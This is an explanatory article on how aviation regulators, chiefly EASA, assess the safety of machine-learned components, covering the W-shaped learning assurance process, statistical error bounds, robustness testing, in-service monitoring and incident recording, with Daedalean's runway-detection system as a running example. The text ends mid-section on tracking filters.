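# Learning assurance, in-service monitoring and incident recording for AI systems

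## Why learned components need different safety evidence

Learning assurance is the planned work and resulting evidence a developer uses to show that a machine-learned component performs well enough in the conditions it was designed for. The term comes from aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed learning assurance as an extension of the methods aircraft makers already use for ordinary software. Once the system is in use, in-service monitoring measures its inputs, outputs and results against stated limits. Incident recording keeps a time-ordered log so that investigators can reconstruct what the system did when something went wrong. Hospitals, carmakers and developers of AI agents also need all three, under different rules.

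The ML component is the part of a system that contains the trained model and the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. It needs different evidence because the usual evidence depends on a person having written down what the software should do.

### How ordinary aircraft software earns approval

DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, is the main rulebook for software on commercial aircraft. The current edition dates from December 2011. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* describes its predecessor as the primary route to regulatory approval for about two decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, of complying with the law. The guidance consists of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that the objectives have been met, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development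 Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

The evidence a developer needs depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Under the US rule for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, which by convention means around one in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it. The rule allows less severe conditions to be more frequent. Engineers assess the severity, then give the software one of five levels, from A (catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* describes how the development and testing requirements become stricter from E to A. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the code. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

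In a simplified example, the high-level requirement for a landing-gear warning might be to sound it if the aircraft is below 500 feet and any of its three landing-gear legs is not locked down. Engineers refine this into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly, a process that a software verification specialist describes in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. The low-level requirements would be to read the height, compare it with 500, read three lock signals and combine the results. Each becomes a line or two of code that can be traced back to it. Testers then try 499 feet and 501 feet, unlock each leg in turn, and measure which parts of the code the tests executed. If no test reached a line, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

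This work does not produce a failure rate for the software. EASA notes that in aviation practice, only hardware fails at random. A software mistake recurs whenever the same conditions arise, so the aim is confidence that the developers have found and corrected the mistakes. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* accordingly defines development assurance as planned and systematic actions to substantiate that errors in requirements, design and implementation have been dealt with. Concluding that software is safe enough because its developer met every objective still requires an argument, and DO-178C leaves much of that argument unstated. NASA's Langley Research Center wrote a report for the FAA to make it explicit.

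### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the same aircraft carries a camera and a neural network that marks the four corners of the runway in each image, to help the pilot line up. The high-level requirement is easy to write, such as marking the corners to within five pixels from five kilometres out. The more detailed requirements below it are hard to write because nobody can list the patterns of pixels that make up a runway. Depending on the image, a runway may be pale, dark, wet, shadowed or half hidden by haze.

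The developers instead collect thousands of images, mark the corners by hand, and let an algorithm adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its output comes close to the hand-drawn marks. The resulting file may hold millions of weights, none of which corresponds to "within five pixels" or to anything else in the requirements. Conventional source code traces to functional requirements, but in machine learning, according to the slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the machine develops the low-level design, and that design does not trace directly to functional needs.

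Coverage also fails as a check. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. Testing a network on one runway photograph would satisfy the metric, but the developers would learn almost nothing about how the network handles other photographs.

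The runway model needs different safety evidence because its developers cannot assume that the result of one test will hold for similar inputs. If the gear warning works at 499 feet, anyone who reads the code can see that it will work at 300. A network that finds the runway in one image may miss it in another that looks much the same to a person, and developers cannot tell which images it will miss by reading the weights. Randomness does not seem to be the cause, although the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group on AI standards, refers to "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Once training stops and the weights stay fixed, the same image can give the same answer every time, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable.

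Conventional methods still cover much of the system, including the code that multiplies the weights and the hardware that runs it. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviewed the existing standards for gaps and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient *on their own*. The missing evidence concerns the data, the training and the measured performance of the trained component. EASA sets out a W-shaped process for producing this evidence, which runs alongside the conventional process.

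Regulators do not fully agree on how much safety evidence should come from the development process and how much from the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries the joint international standard now in draft puts too much emphasis on the process. The FAA wants evidence about the model itself, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input. For the runway model, neither kind of evidence seems sufficient alone, because a careful process does not establish an error rate, and an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which images were used to measure it. In the meantime, both sides are keeping learned components out of the most dangerous functions. EASA initially excludes levels A and B, and the first issue of the draft standard goes no higher than level C. EUROCAE's target publication date is 31 December 2026.

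### What the developers have to show instead

The developers need to write down the conditions in which the model is supposed to work before they collect any images. This description is called the operational design domain (ODD). It is a set of operating parameters, each with the range and distribution of values that the designers intend the ML component to handle. For the runway model, the parameters would include distance, approach angle, time of day and visibility. EASA adds sensor properties, such as a camera's brightness and contrast and blur from vibration. The range of one parameter can depend on another. For example, the model might have to work from five kilometres away in clear air but only from two in haze.

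The images then go into three separate sets. Training data determine the weights. Validation data help the developers choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers in the network. Test data serve only to measure the finished model. Keeping the sets separate takes care, because two frames taken a fraction of a second apart in the same landing video are nearly the same picture. If one goes into training and the other into testing, the score mostly measures how well the model remembers its training images.

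Generalisation is the ability to perform well on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Write E_in for the model's average error on the data used to build it, and E_out for its expected error on new images from the same conditions. The generalisation gap is then

E_out − E_in.

Developers cannot directly observe a model's error rate on new data (E_out), so they look for an upper limit on the gap between it and the error rate on development data (E_in), and add that limit to E_in. For example, if a hypothetical model fails on 2% of its development images and the gap is at most one percentage point, it should fail on no more than 3% of new images.

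As EASA warns, such errors are averages, and an average can hide conditions in which the model fails far more often. If 5% of the images show dusk and the model fails on 40% of those, dusk accounts for two of the three percentage points, and the model fails on only about 1% of the other images. The 3% figure is then a poor guide to how the model will perform for a pilot landing at dusk. EASA therefore suggests, as one step, looking for regions of the ODD where errors are concentrated.

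Low failure rates are even harder to demonstrate. To claim with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than one image in a million, the developers would need to test it on about three million independent images without a single failure. (If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is roughly 3/p.) Consecutive video frames are not independent, so collecting that many images is difficult.

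Robustness is the ability to keep up performance under all foreseeable conditions, including adverse ones: rare combinations of parameters, inputs from outside the ODD, and deliberate attacks. EASA gives the example of someone projecting images onto a runway, so that a landing aid alerts the pilot to an object that is not there. Part of robustness is stability, which has an exact form. For an image x and a slightly altered image x′, the model f is stable if

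‖x′ − x‖ < δ implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε,

where δ and ε are small positive tolerances. If a trace of haze moves the predicted corners by 200 pixels, the model fails this test however good its average score.

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, compared with the development data. If an airport replaces its runway lights or a camera lens clouds with age, the images may no longer resemble those in the training set. If an airport turns an old runway into a taxiway, much the same image has a different correct output. Either kind of drift may change the error rate of an unchanged model.

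### Why approval cannot be the last check

All this evidence depends on the developers' description of the conditions the model will meet, which may be incomplete. EASA uses the word "novelty" for data that fall inside every range the developers listed but that they would have excluded had they thought of one more parameter. Suppose the developers did not list standing water. An image of low sun glaring off a wet runway would then count as within the ODD, but the test set could easily contain no such image, because the developers used the same ODD to choose the test images. More testing of the same kind will not reliably expose the omission, but flying the aircraft may.

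Aviation already uses evidence from service. Manufacturers must collect and analyse reports of trouble and tell the authority about potentially unsafe conditions, and the authority can then order a correction. The FAA circular also requires developers to examine the service history of old software before reusing it. But the runway model can go out of date even if nobody made a mistake, whereas a problem with the gear warning would normally expose a mistake that had been there from the start.

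EASA therefore wants the developer to choose metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods before the system enters service, and to use operational data to check whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold. It calls this continuous safety assessment. EASA (2026) suggests that Asia-Pacific aviation authorities ask applicants early on how they will detect and manage data drift, degraded performance, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

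Monitoring in flight is limited because there are no hand-marked runway corners to compare with the model's output. The operator can instead compare the output with an independent source, such as the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, or use out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike those in the development data. This check can be fairly simple for a handful of numerical inputs, but EASA acknowledges that it can be much more complicated for images.

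An incident provides evidence that doesn't show up in a trend line. Suppose the model places the runway forty metres too far left on one approach, and the pilot breaks off the landing. The fleet's average error hardly changes, but investigators who have the images, the outputs and the exact model version can reproduce the error by running the same model on the same images. They can then remove a shadow or change the brightness to see whether the error goes away. With the gear warning, they could have read the code and found the faulty line. A trained network has no such line, so investigators depend far more on the recorded input. EASA accordingly names investigation as a purpose of data recording, alongside monitoring safety and performance. If the cause turns out to be glare from standing water, the developers know which parameter they had missed.

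### What a safety investigation is for

A safety investigation is an official inquiry that aims to prevent a recurrence. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, prevention is the sole objective of an accident investigation, which does not apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. The board is independent of the FAA, which is important because the FAA's approval of an aircraft may have contributed to the accident. It determines a probable cause and issues recommendations but cannot enforce them. Federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages, although litigants may use its investigators' factual records. The hope is that people will speak more freely if they do not expect the report to be used against them.

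A court decides whether a particular person or company broke the law or owes compensation, and it can reach a sound verdict without establishing why a model misread an image. A company's internal review may find the technical cause faster than anyone else, since the company holds the data and knows the system. But the company also chooses the review's scope, decides what to publish and may be worried about a lawsuit.

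All of them depend on what the machine recorded. Airliners carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, both in housings built to survive a crash. The flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, airspeed and control positions. For the runway model, the two recorders would preserve the late turn and the pilot's remarks about it, but not the camera images from before the turn.

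In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots and autonomous systems with an "ethical black box". Like a flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that this record would be critical to finding out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and also who was responsible, which aviation's no-blame inquiries do not try to establish.

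## The European aviation regulator's learning assurance process

The developers of the runway model need to produce their evidence in an order that a regulator can follow and check, and EASA's W-shaped process sets one out. Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests of each level. A learned component goes through two rounds of building and checking, so its diagram is a W. The developers train a model on their own computers and verify it, then convert it into a version that can run on the aircraft and verify that version. A dotted line across the W separates the existing methods for aircraft systems, which apply above it, from the new ones, which apply below.

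The agency's Concept Paper Issue 02 describes the process in about thirty pages of numbered objectives, most with a suggested way to meet them. The applicant, meaning the company that seeks approval, is responsible for meeting the objectives. It must first write a learning assurance plan that explains how it will meet the rest. The steps overlap in practice, since developers may have to go back and collect more data after a poor test result.

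### Requirements before data

The applicant derives the ML component's requirements from the needs of the aircraft system. These requirements must cover what the component does, its performance, its security and its connections to other equipment. They must also specify how it will check its operating conditions, detect unfamiliar inputs and record data, so the developers settle these matters before training begins.

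EASA distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) of the machine-learning component from the operational domain of the whole system, and asks the applicant to trace one to the other. The ODD can be narrower. For example, an airline might fly in heavy rain with a runway model designed only for light rain, so the pilot or another part of the system has to handle heavy rain. Occasionally the ODD is wider, because training on a broader range of conditions can improve the model within the system's operational domain.

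The applicant then writes data quality requirements. These cover how accurate and detailed each kind of data must be, where it comes from, how people should label it, and how the applicant will check that it wasn't corrupted in storage. Specialists review the ODD's parameters, ranges and dependencies for correctness and completeness. A reviewer might ask about standing water at this point. If nobody does, the later development steps are unlikely to make up for it, because they all start from the ODD.

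Training also creates requirements that do not come from the needs of the aircraft. For instance, if the model turns out to need a minimum image contrast, that becomes a requirement on the camera. The applicant has to pass these requirements to the engineers doing the safety assessment, so they can work out what happens when one is not met. By the end of this stage, a regulator can inspect the reviewed requirements, the ODD and a preliminary design of the component.

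### Collecting, labelling and dividing the data

The applicant identifies its data sources and collects data to match the ODD. Where real images are scarce, EASA allows altered copies (rotated, flipped or cropped) and synthetic images. These can help the model learn, but altered copies of the same photograph are not independent evidence of the model's performance.

People then label the data following written rules. If they consistently mark the runway corners at the edge of the paint instead of the edge of the tarmac, the model will learn the same error. The test set will contain it too, so the test score won't reveal it. EASA therefore wants the labels checked with special care. It also warns about using one camera in development and another in service, relying on a single source of data, and deleting data wrongly taken for outliers.

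The developers document every cleaning operation so that someone else could reproduce the cleaned data from the original files. For safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets, though EASA is prepared to relax this rule where the criticality is low. Ideally, the test set consists of real data, with synthetic data for cases that are hard to collect, such as flight beyond the aircraft's normal limits.

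A data set is complete if it covers the whole ODD, and representative if the conditions appear in it in the right proportions. To check completeness, the applicant can divide the ODD into boxes, such as approaches from two to three kilometres at dusk in light haze, and count the images in each. Standard statistical tests can compare the distribution of simple quantities, such as time of day or image brightness, with the expected one. EASA concedes that such tests may be too shallow for the images themselves, because nobody can codify every possible background. It suggests a function that returns a high probability for data sets from the intended distribution and a low one for others. If that function is itself a learned model, the applicant presumably needs evidence that it works too.

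This stage produces the three data sets, a trail from each item back to its source, and the results of the checks.

### Training the model and testing it

Before training, the applicant writes down the model's architecture, the learning algorithm, the method for setting the initial weights, and the levels of performance and stability it will accept. Fixing these levels beforehand makes it harder to settle for whatever training produces. The applicant also confirms that the model cannot keep learning in service, because EASA will not accept such applications at this stage.

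The training records include curves of the model's error during training and its performance on the validation data. The applicant must also show that it can reproduce the training. A very simple model may have high bias, which means it misses the pattern in the data however long it trains. A very flexible model may have high variance, which means it changes a great deal when developers swap some training images for others. Developers can estimate both by repeating the training on resampled data.

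The developers use the test set only after they have a trained model they are happy with. They measure the error, pass the result to the safety assessment and test the model against each requirement. If the result is poor and they retrain the model, they may need a new test set, because they have seen which images the model failed on and could raise its score on those images without improving it on any others.

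The developers also disturb the training, by replacing images, adding label errors or starting from different weights, to check whether the algorithm still produces much the same model. They then disturb the finished model's inputs throughout the ODD, for instance by adding sensor noise. To check robustness, they test the model on snow and fog, inputs from outside the ODD, and adversarial inputs, which are constructed to make the model fail. An optimisation program can search for adversarial inputs, and the developers can add those it finds to the training data and train the model again. The evidence from this stage consists of test results, an analysis showing that the tests cover every requirement, and a full description of the model for the engineers who will implement it.

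### Moving the model onto the aircraft

The developers freeze the weights, remove the parts used only for training, and convert the model to a format that the aircraft's computer can run. EASA calls the result the inference model. At this stage, EASA allows only changes that keep the model's behaviour within agreed tolerances. Pruning, which deletes weights that contribute little, and quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, can alter behaviour, so the applicant has to treat them as part of training and assess their effects there.

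Ordinary aviation rules govern the code and chips that run the model, but EASA expects that graphics processors will need new guidance because tasks running on them can interfere with one another in complex ways.

The developers run the same test set through the inference model and explain any difference from the earlier results. Even a different mathematical library may cause a difference. The developers also repeat the stability and robustness tests, install the component on its target computer, and test it again with the real camera and the neighbouring systems connected.

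EASA then asks for what it calls "verification of verification", a check that the earlier checks were correct and complete. The applicant reassesses the ODD using what it learned during development, confirms that the test data cover all of it, and examines the model's performance across every pair of ODD parameters. It also confirms that the test procedures were correct and that each discrepancy has a justification. The applicant then uses conventional methods to verify the component's requirements in the complete system. Throughout, it keeps the data sets, tools and model under version control so it can retrieve exactly what it tested.

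A company that buys a ready-made model did not train it, so EASA lets it rely on the supplier's documentation for most of the training objectives. If the documentation is insufficient, the objectives apply to the buyer. The buyer also has to deactivate functions that it does not use. With conventional software this can mean switching off a module, but in a large network the same weights may serve several functions, so it is not obvious how to deactivate only the unused ones.

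### How much a test result can prove

EASA asks the applicant for a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on the generalisation gap, E_out − E_in. Such a limit is a statement of probability, since the developers might by bad luck have collected an unusually easy set of images. It has the form

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the largest gap they will tolerate and δ is the accepted probability that the data misled them.

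Statistical learning theory can derive a limit from the complexity of the model. One measure of complexity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. It is the size of the largest set of examples that models of a given kind could sort into two classes in every possible way. If d is 1,000, there is some set of 1,000 images for which the model could fit any labels at all, including random ones, so a perfect score on those images would be no evidence that it had learned anything. For m training examples, the limit that EASA gives is

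gap < √[(d ln(2m/d) + ln(1/δ)) / m].

The limit falls as the amount of training data grows and rises with the complexity of the model. With a million training images and δ = 0.001, a very simple kind of model with a VC dimension (d) of 10 has a limit of about 0.011. A neural network with millions of weights can easily have a VC dimension of a million or more. At d = 1,000,000 the limit is 0.83, so a network that made no mistakes in training might still fail on up to 83% of new images. Reducing the limit to 0.01 for such a network would take roughly 124 billion images.

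The formula gives loose limits for large networks because it has to hold for every model of that kind and every possible distribution of data. A large network could memorise random labels, so the limit has to allow for that, even though training on real photographs usually produces a much better model. EASA accepts that the limits for large models are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data, but it does not rule out tighter ones in future.

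Testing offers a way round this, because a limit from an independent test set does not depend on the model's complexity. Count each test case as 0 if the model is right and 1 if it is wrong. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, says that the probability of the test error falling short of the true error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²) for n independent cases. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

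E_out ≤ E_test + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)].

For 100,000 test images and δ = 0.001, the added margin is about 0.0059. A model that failed on 1% of the test images would fail on at most about 1.6% of new ones. The drawback, as EASA notes, is that the applicant needs a large test set on top of the training set. Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many test images.

The result holds only if the images are independent, come from the same distribution as the images in service, and had no influence on the model. It is also a rate per image. If the runway model processes one image a second during a three-minute approach, an error rate of 0.59% means about one wrong image per approach, which a perfect score on 100,000 images would not rule out under this formula.

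When there are no failures, the rule from the previous section gives a tighter limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 100,000 images, that is one failure in about 33,000, or one in every 185 approaches. The rule also applies to hours of operation. Showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 independent hours without a failure, which is a year's flying for a hundred aircraft at 3,000 hours each. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours. By convention, one in 100,000 flight hours is the limit for a "major" failure condition, which corresponds to software level C, the highest level currently open to machine learning. For a catastrophic condition, the limit is one in a billion, and showing that would take three billion hours without a failure. If the developers retrain the model during the count, they strictly have to start again.

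This makes it impractical to show that the model meets aviation's failure rates by testing the model alone. An applicant can make a more believable claim about the whole system if other parts of it catch the model's mistakes.

Even a tight limit on the average can hide a dangerous region, as in the dusk example. If the ODD consists of regions, each making up a share pₖ of the images and having an error rate Eₖ, then

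E_out = Σ pₖEₖ.

A region with a very small share of the images hardly affects the average. If low sun on a wet runway accounts for 0.1% of images and the model fails on every one, that adds only 0.001 to the average, well inside the margin of 0.0059. A representative test set of 100,000 images would contain about 100 from this region, and the margin for those alone, at the same confidence, would be 0.19. The developers would need to collect far more such images and report the results separately.

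EASA's check on pairs of parameters reduces the number of combinations to examine. Ten parameters split into five ranges each give 1,125 combinations of two ranges, compared with nearly ten million combinations of all ten. However, the check could miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as low sun, a wet surface and a shallow approach.

### What the MLEAP project found

EASA left parts of the process open until research could show which methods work. A two-year EU-funded project studied three of the hardest topics: data quality, generalisation and robustness. The MLEAP Consortium published the results in May 2024 as *Machine Learning Application Approval*. Its members were Airbus Protect (a subsidiary of Airbus), LNE (the French national testing laboratory) and Numalis (which sells software for analysing neural networks).

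The researchers worked on three aviation tasks. The first was to transcribe air traffic controllers' spoken instructions despite noise and different accents, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong. The second was to find dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third was to reproduce, with a neural network, the contents of the large lookup tables in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. They tried most methods on small, familiar data sets before applying them to these tasks.

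The team's work on data had modest results. They reviewed over 80 sources and identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. One method they tested, principal component analysis, reduces data with many dimensions to two or three so that an expert can look for gaps and clusters in a plot. Some methods gave useful hints for tables and images, but those applied to speech did not help. No method could isolate the effect of even some of the factors, and the MLEAP Consortium concluded that all the methods give "fuzzy" information that needs rigorous expert analysis.

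Part of the difficulty seems unavoidable, because measuring completeness objectively would require knowing the full extent and distribution of what the data describe, and a developer who knew that much about runways would have less need for machine learning. The consortium also notes that a model may need extra examples of rare cases to learn them, but adding them makes the data less representative. For the runway model, it probably makes sense to add examples of rare conditions to the training data, keep the test set representative, and test the rare conditions separately.

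Consistent with the mathematics above, the researchers obtained precise limits on the generalisation gap for moderately sized networks in aviation tasks, but the limits for deep networks were inconclusive. They also warn that some published measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so an applicant who relied on one could choose the worse model. In the ACAS Xu data, some outputs were much rarer than others. The researchers tried two remedies for this imbalance, and neither clearly improved generalisation, though they might help with stability.

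The consortium was also wary of overall accuracy scores. In its report, it asks what 95% accuracy means for an application and how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed. For the damage detector, missing 5% of small scratches at random would be a nuisance, but missing every dent of a certain shape could be dangerous.

The project compared three families of methods for assessing robustness. Statistical methods run the model on many altered inputs and measure how its performance changes. They are the simplest to apply but can test only a tiny fraction of possible images. Formal methods prove a property mathematically. One kind turns the network's calculations into constraints and uses a solver to check whether any allowed change in the input could violate the property. Another, abstract interpretation, follows a whole range of inputs through the network at once, using approximations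 that may be too conservative to prove a property that holds. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely partly on human judgement, and the MLEAP Consortium suggests considering them for less critical applications.

Formal proofs can cover untested inputs, but most are local. Developers might prove that no small change in brightness moves the predicted corners in one photograph by more than five pixels, but this proves nothing about the next photograph. Proofs over the whole input space are possible only for some models with few inputs. The researchers recommend combining the methods, and conclude from their experiments that EASA's stability and robustness requirements are workable. The experiments are good evidence that developers can carry out the activities, but weaker evidence that the activities would catch most of the dangerous failures in a large vision model.

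### When an objective cannot be met in full

An applicant could therefore follow every step for a large network and still lack a useful theoretical limit on its error, proof that its data are complete, or any guarantee about its behaviour on images that fall between those tested. Perhaps nobody can check whether these objectives have been fully met. EASA does not really dispute this, since its concept paper leaves completeness to expert judgement in most cases and describes formal methods as limited to local evaluations.

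The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position. In comments to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it says "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. It wants AI to meet the same certification standards as any other aircraft system. Interpreted strictly, this position would exclude most large neural networks, however well they performed in tests.

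EASA's approach is to compensate for what the applicant cannot show. Safety engineers can add a margin by assuming the upper limit on the error instead of the measured error. For example, if the model fails on 1% of test images, they might plan for 1.6%. The applicant can also narrow the operational design domain to conditions where the model performs well, and leave other conditions to the pilot or conventional equipment.

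System architecture can reduce the risk further. Suppose the runway model is wrong on 0.6% of images, and a separate monitor catches 99% of these errors by comparing the model's output with the aircraft's satellite position. Undetected errors then occur on 0.006% of images. This calculation assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the model does. That is fairly plausible because satellite positioning does not depend on visibility. It would be much less plausible if the monitor were a second neural network using the same camera, because the same haze could cause both to fail.

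The concept paper covers any remaining risk in a separate part on safety risk mitigation. There, the applicant considers whether the system needs another layer of protection, such as a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor rejects the model's output. The limit on criticality serves a similar purpose by keeping systems supported by the least certain evidence out of functions where a failure could destroy the aircraft.

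This seems a reasonable answer for a landing aid, because a pilot can look out of the window and the aircraft has other ways to find the runway. The answer gets weaker as the system depends more on the model. If a network is the only means of spotting an obstacle, there may be no independent source to check it against, and the gap in evidence about the model then leaves a gap in the evidence about the aircraft.

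### From research report to proposed rule

The W-shaped process began in a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up working on autonomous flight. EASA describes their 2020 report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, as a first major step in defining learning assurance. It relied on certain assumptions and a single use case, which the agency planned to generalise. A second report in 2021 covered topics the first had largely left out, including how to implement the trained model on the target hardware.

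EASA published its first usable guidance in December 2021, for what it calls Level 1 systems, which assist a person. Issue 02, the next step on the agency's AI roadmap, added Level 2 systems, which make decisions or take actions automatically under human oversight. EASA presents the paper as a set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance, but it can apply them to a particular project through a Certification Review Item. An applicant may therefore have to address the objectives well before they become general rules.

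The rules come from rulemaking task RMT.0742. In the task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA gives the first objective as ensuring that AI is trustworthy enough for safe use in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act. The Act, in force since August 2024, amended the EU's basic aviation regulation so that aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. On 10 November 2025 the agency published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety while allowing AI into more areas of aviation.

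NPA 2025-07 sets general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Like the concept paper, it would require independent data sets and rule out learning in service. Developers could still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) noted that the proposal also leaves room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

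The technical guidance has moved ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026 the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers Level 3, or advanced automation, where the person may be in a different place from the aircraft or not present at all. The problem from the previous section is most serious at Level 3, because there may be nobody to notice that the model has misplaced the runway.

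The proposed rules are not yet in force. Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. On 10 September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses. The second proposal was still to come. For now, an applicant works with the existing certification rules, the concept paper as guidance, and whatever it can agree with EASA about its project.

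### The industry standard and the American approach

Regulators tend to recognise engineering standards that industry and authorities have drafted together, such as DO-178C, rather than write the detailed methods themselves. The standard for machine learning is to be ARP6983, known in Europe as ED-324, from a joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE formed in 2019.

The draft resembles EASA's process in many ways but covers less. It deals only with supervised learning, where the training data include the correct answers, and leaves out information security and human factors. EASA's guidance covers both, along with ethics, and allows unsupervised learning in components of low criticality. The draft defines an ML component as something that can contain several pieces of software and hardware or be only part of one, so developers can draw a boundary around the learned functions and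 use existing standards for everything outside it.

According to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, a deployed model is software, and so is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The slides also say that safety in machine learning means performing at set thresholds and accepting some error. The two positions are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its agreed error rate. A model that is correct in this sense can still misplace the runway on a given approach. Most people would not use the word this way, and engineers do not use it this way for the landing-gear warning.

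Work on the standard has been slow. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development that month, and the target has since moved to the end of 2026. EUROCAE plans supporting information and a study of reinforcement learning for June 2027. If EASA wants applicants to use the standard as a way to meet its rules, it will have little settled text for the newer techniques in Proposed Issue 03.

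The FAA has not produced a counterpart to EASA's long list of objectives. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which continues to change. The roadmap favours introducing AI in small steps, starting with lower-risk uses, and relying on industry standards where possible. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), in the US transport department's research library, covers three years of work on methods for verifying and validating learned systems, and reports that it is still uncertain how to certify them with confidence.

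The FAA prefers evidence about the finished model, which EASA's W-shaped process also includes in its performance and stability tests. The two regulators disagree about what should happen when that evidence conflicts with evidence about the development process. For example, one runway model might have excellent records of its data and training but a loose limit on its error, while another has patchy records but very few failures on a million independent test images. EASA's objectives would make the second model hard to approve, while the FAA's stated priorities would seem to favour it. Patchy records would still weaken the second model's case, though, because nobody could rule out that some of the test images had been in the training data.

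## Aircraft systems put through learning assurance

Daedalean built a real counterpart to the runway model in the earlier examples, a landing guidance system that uses a camera to find the runway. EASA staff worked with the company to determine what evidence the system's neural network would need, and later did the same for a Daedalean system that detects other aircraft. In Brazil, Embraer won approval for a much smaller learned component that helps warn pilots that they may run off the end of a runway.

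### Daedalean's landing guidance

The landing project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and produced the report that introduced the W-shaped process. A follow-up ran until May 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes both projects. Six of its authors worked for EASA and seven for Daedalean, so Daedalean helped write the method that a regulator might later use to judge its products. *CoDANN II* warns readers not to expect any future certification based on it.

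The network takes a camera image and returns the likelihood that a runway is in view and the positions of the runway's four corners. Ordinary software can then use the corners to estimate where the aircraft is relative to the runway.

A natural error measure is the distance in pixels between the predicted corners and the true ones, but the same pixel error causes a larger position error when the aircraft is farther from the runway. Suppose each pixel covers a tenth of a degree and the runway is 45 metres wide. From three kilometres away, the runway is between eight and nine pixels across. If the network makes it one pixel too wide, the software will place the aircraft about 300 metres too close. From one kilometre away, the runway is about 26 pixels across, and the same mistake shifts the estimate by only about 40 metres. The developers therefore need to calculate the allowable pixel error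 at each distance from the position error that the aircraft can tolerate there.

The network can fail by missing a runway, reporting one that isn't there, or misplacing a runway's corners. If the guidance disappears, the pilot will probably notice. A runway drawn slightly to the left of the real one is more dangerous because it looks plausible. The safety assessment has to treat these failures separately.

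Daedalean has tested the landing guidance in the cockpit of an Eclipse jet, with the results shown on a tablet. The landing system is also a worked example in EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. EASA says developers have partially applied the guidelines in the paper's examples. The system is a good illustration of the method, but its inclusion is not an approval by EASA.

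### From one image to a whole approach

A network that misplaced the runway in one image out of a hundred would be far too unreliable to follow image by image. Developers therefore pass its output through a tracking filter, which combines successive images. A common type, the Kalman filter, predicts where a corner should appear next, given the aircraft's motion, and compares that prediction with the network's answer. It then settles on a point between the two. The share of the distance that it moves towards the network's answer is

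K = P / (P + R),

where P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the network's answer.

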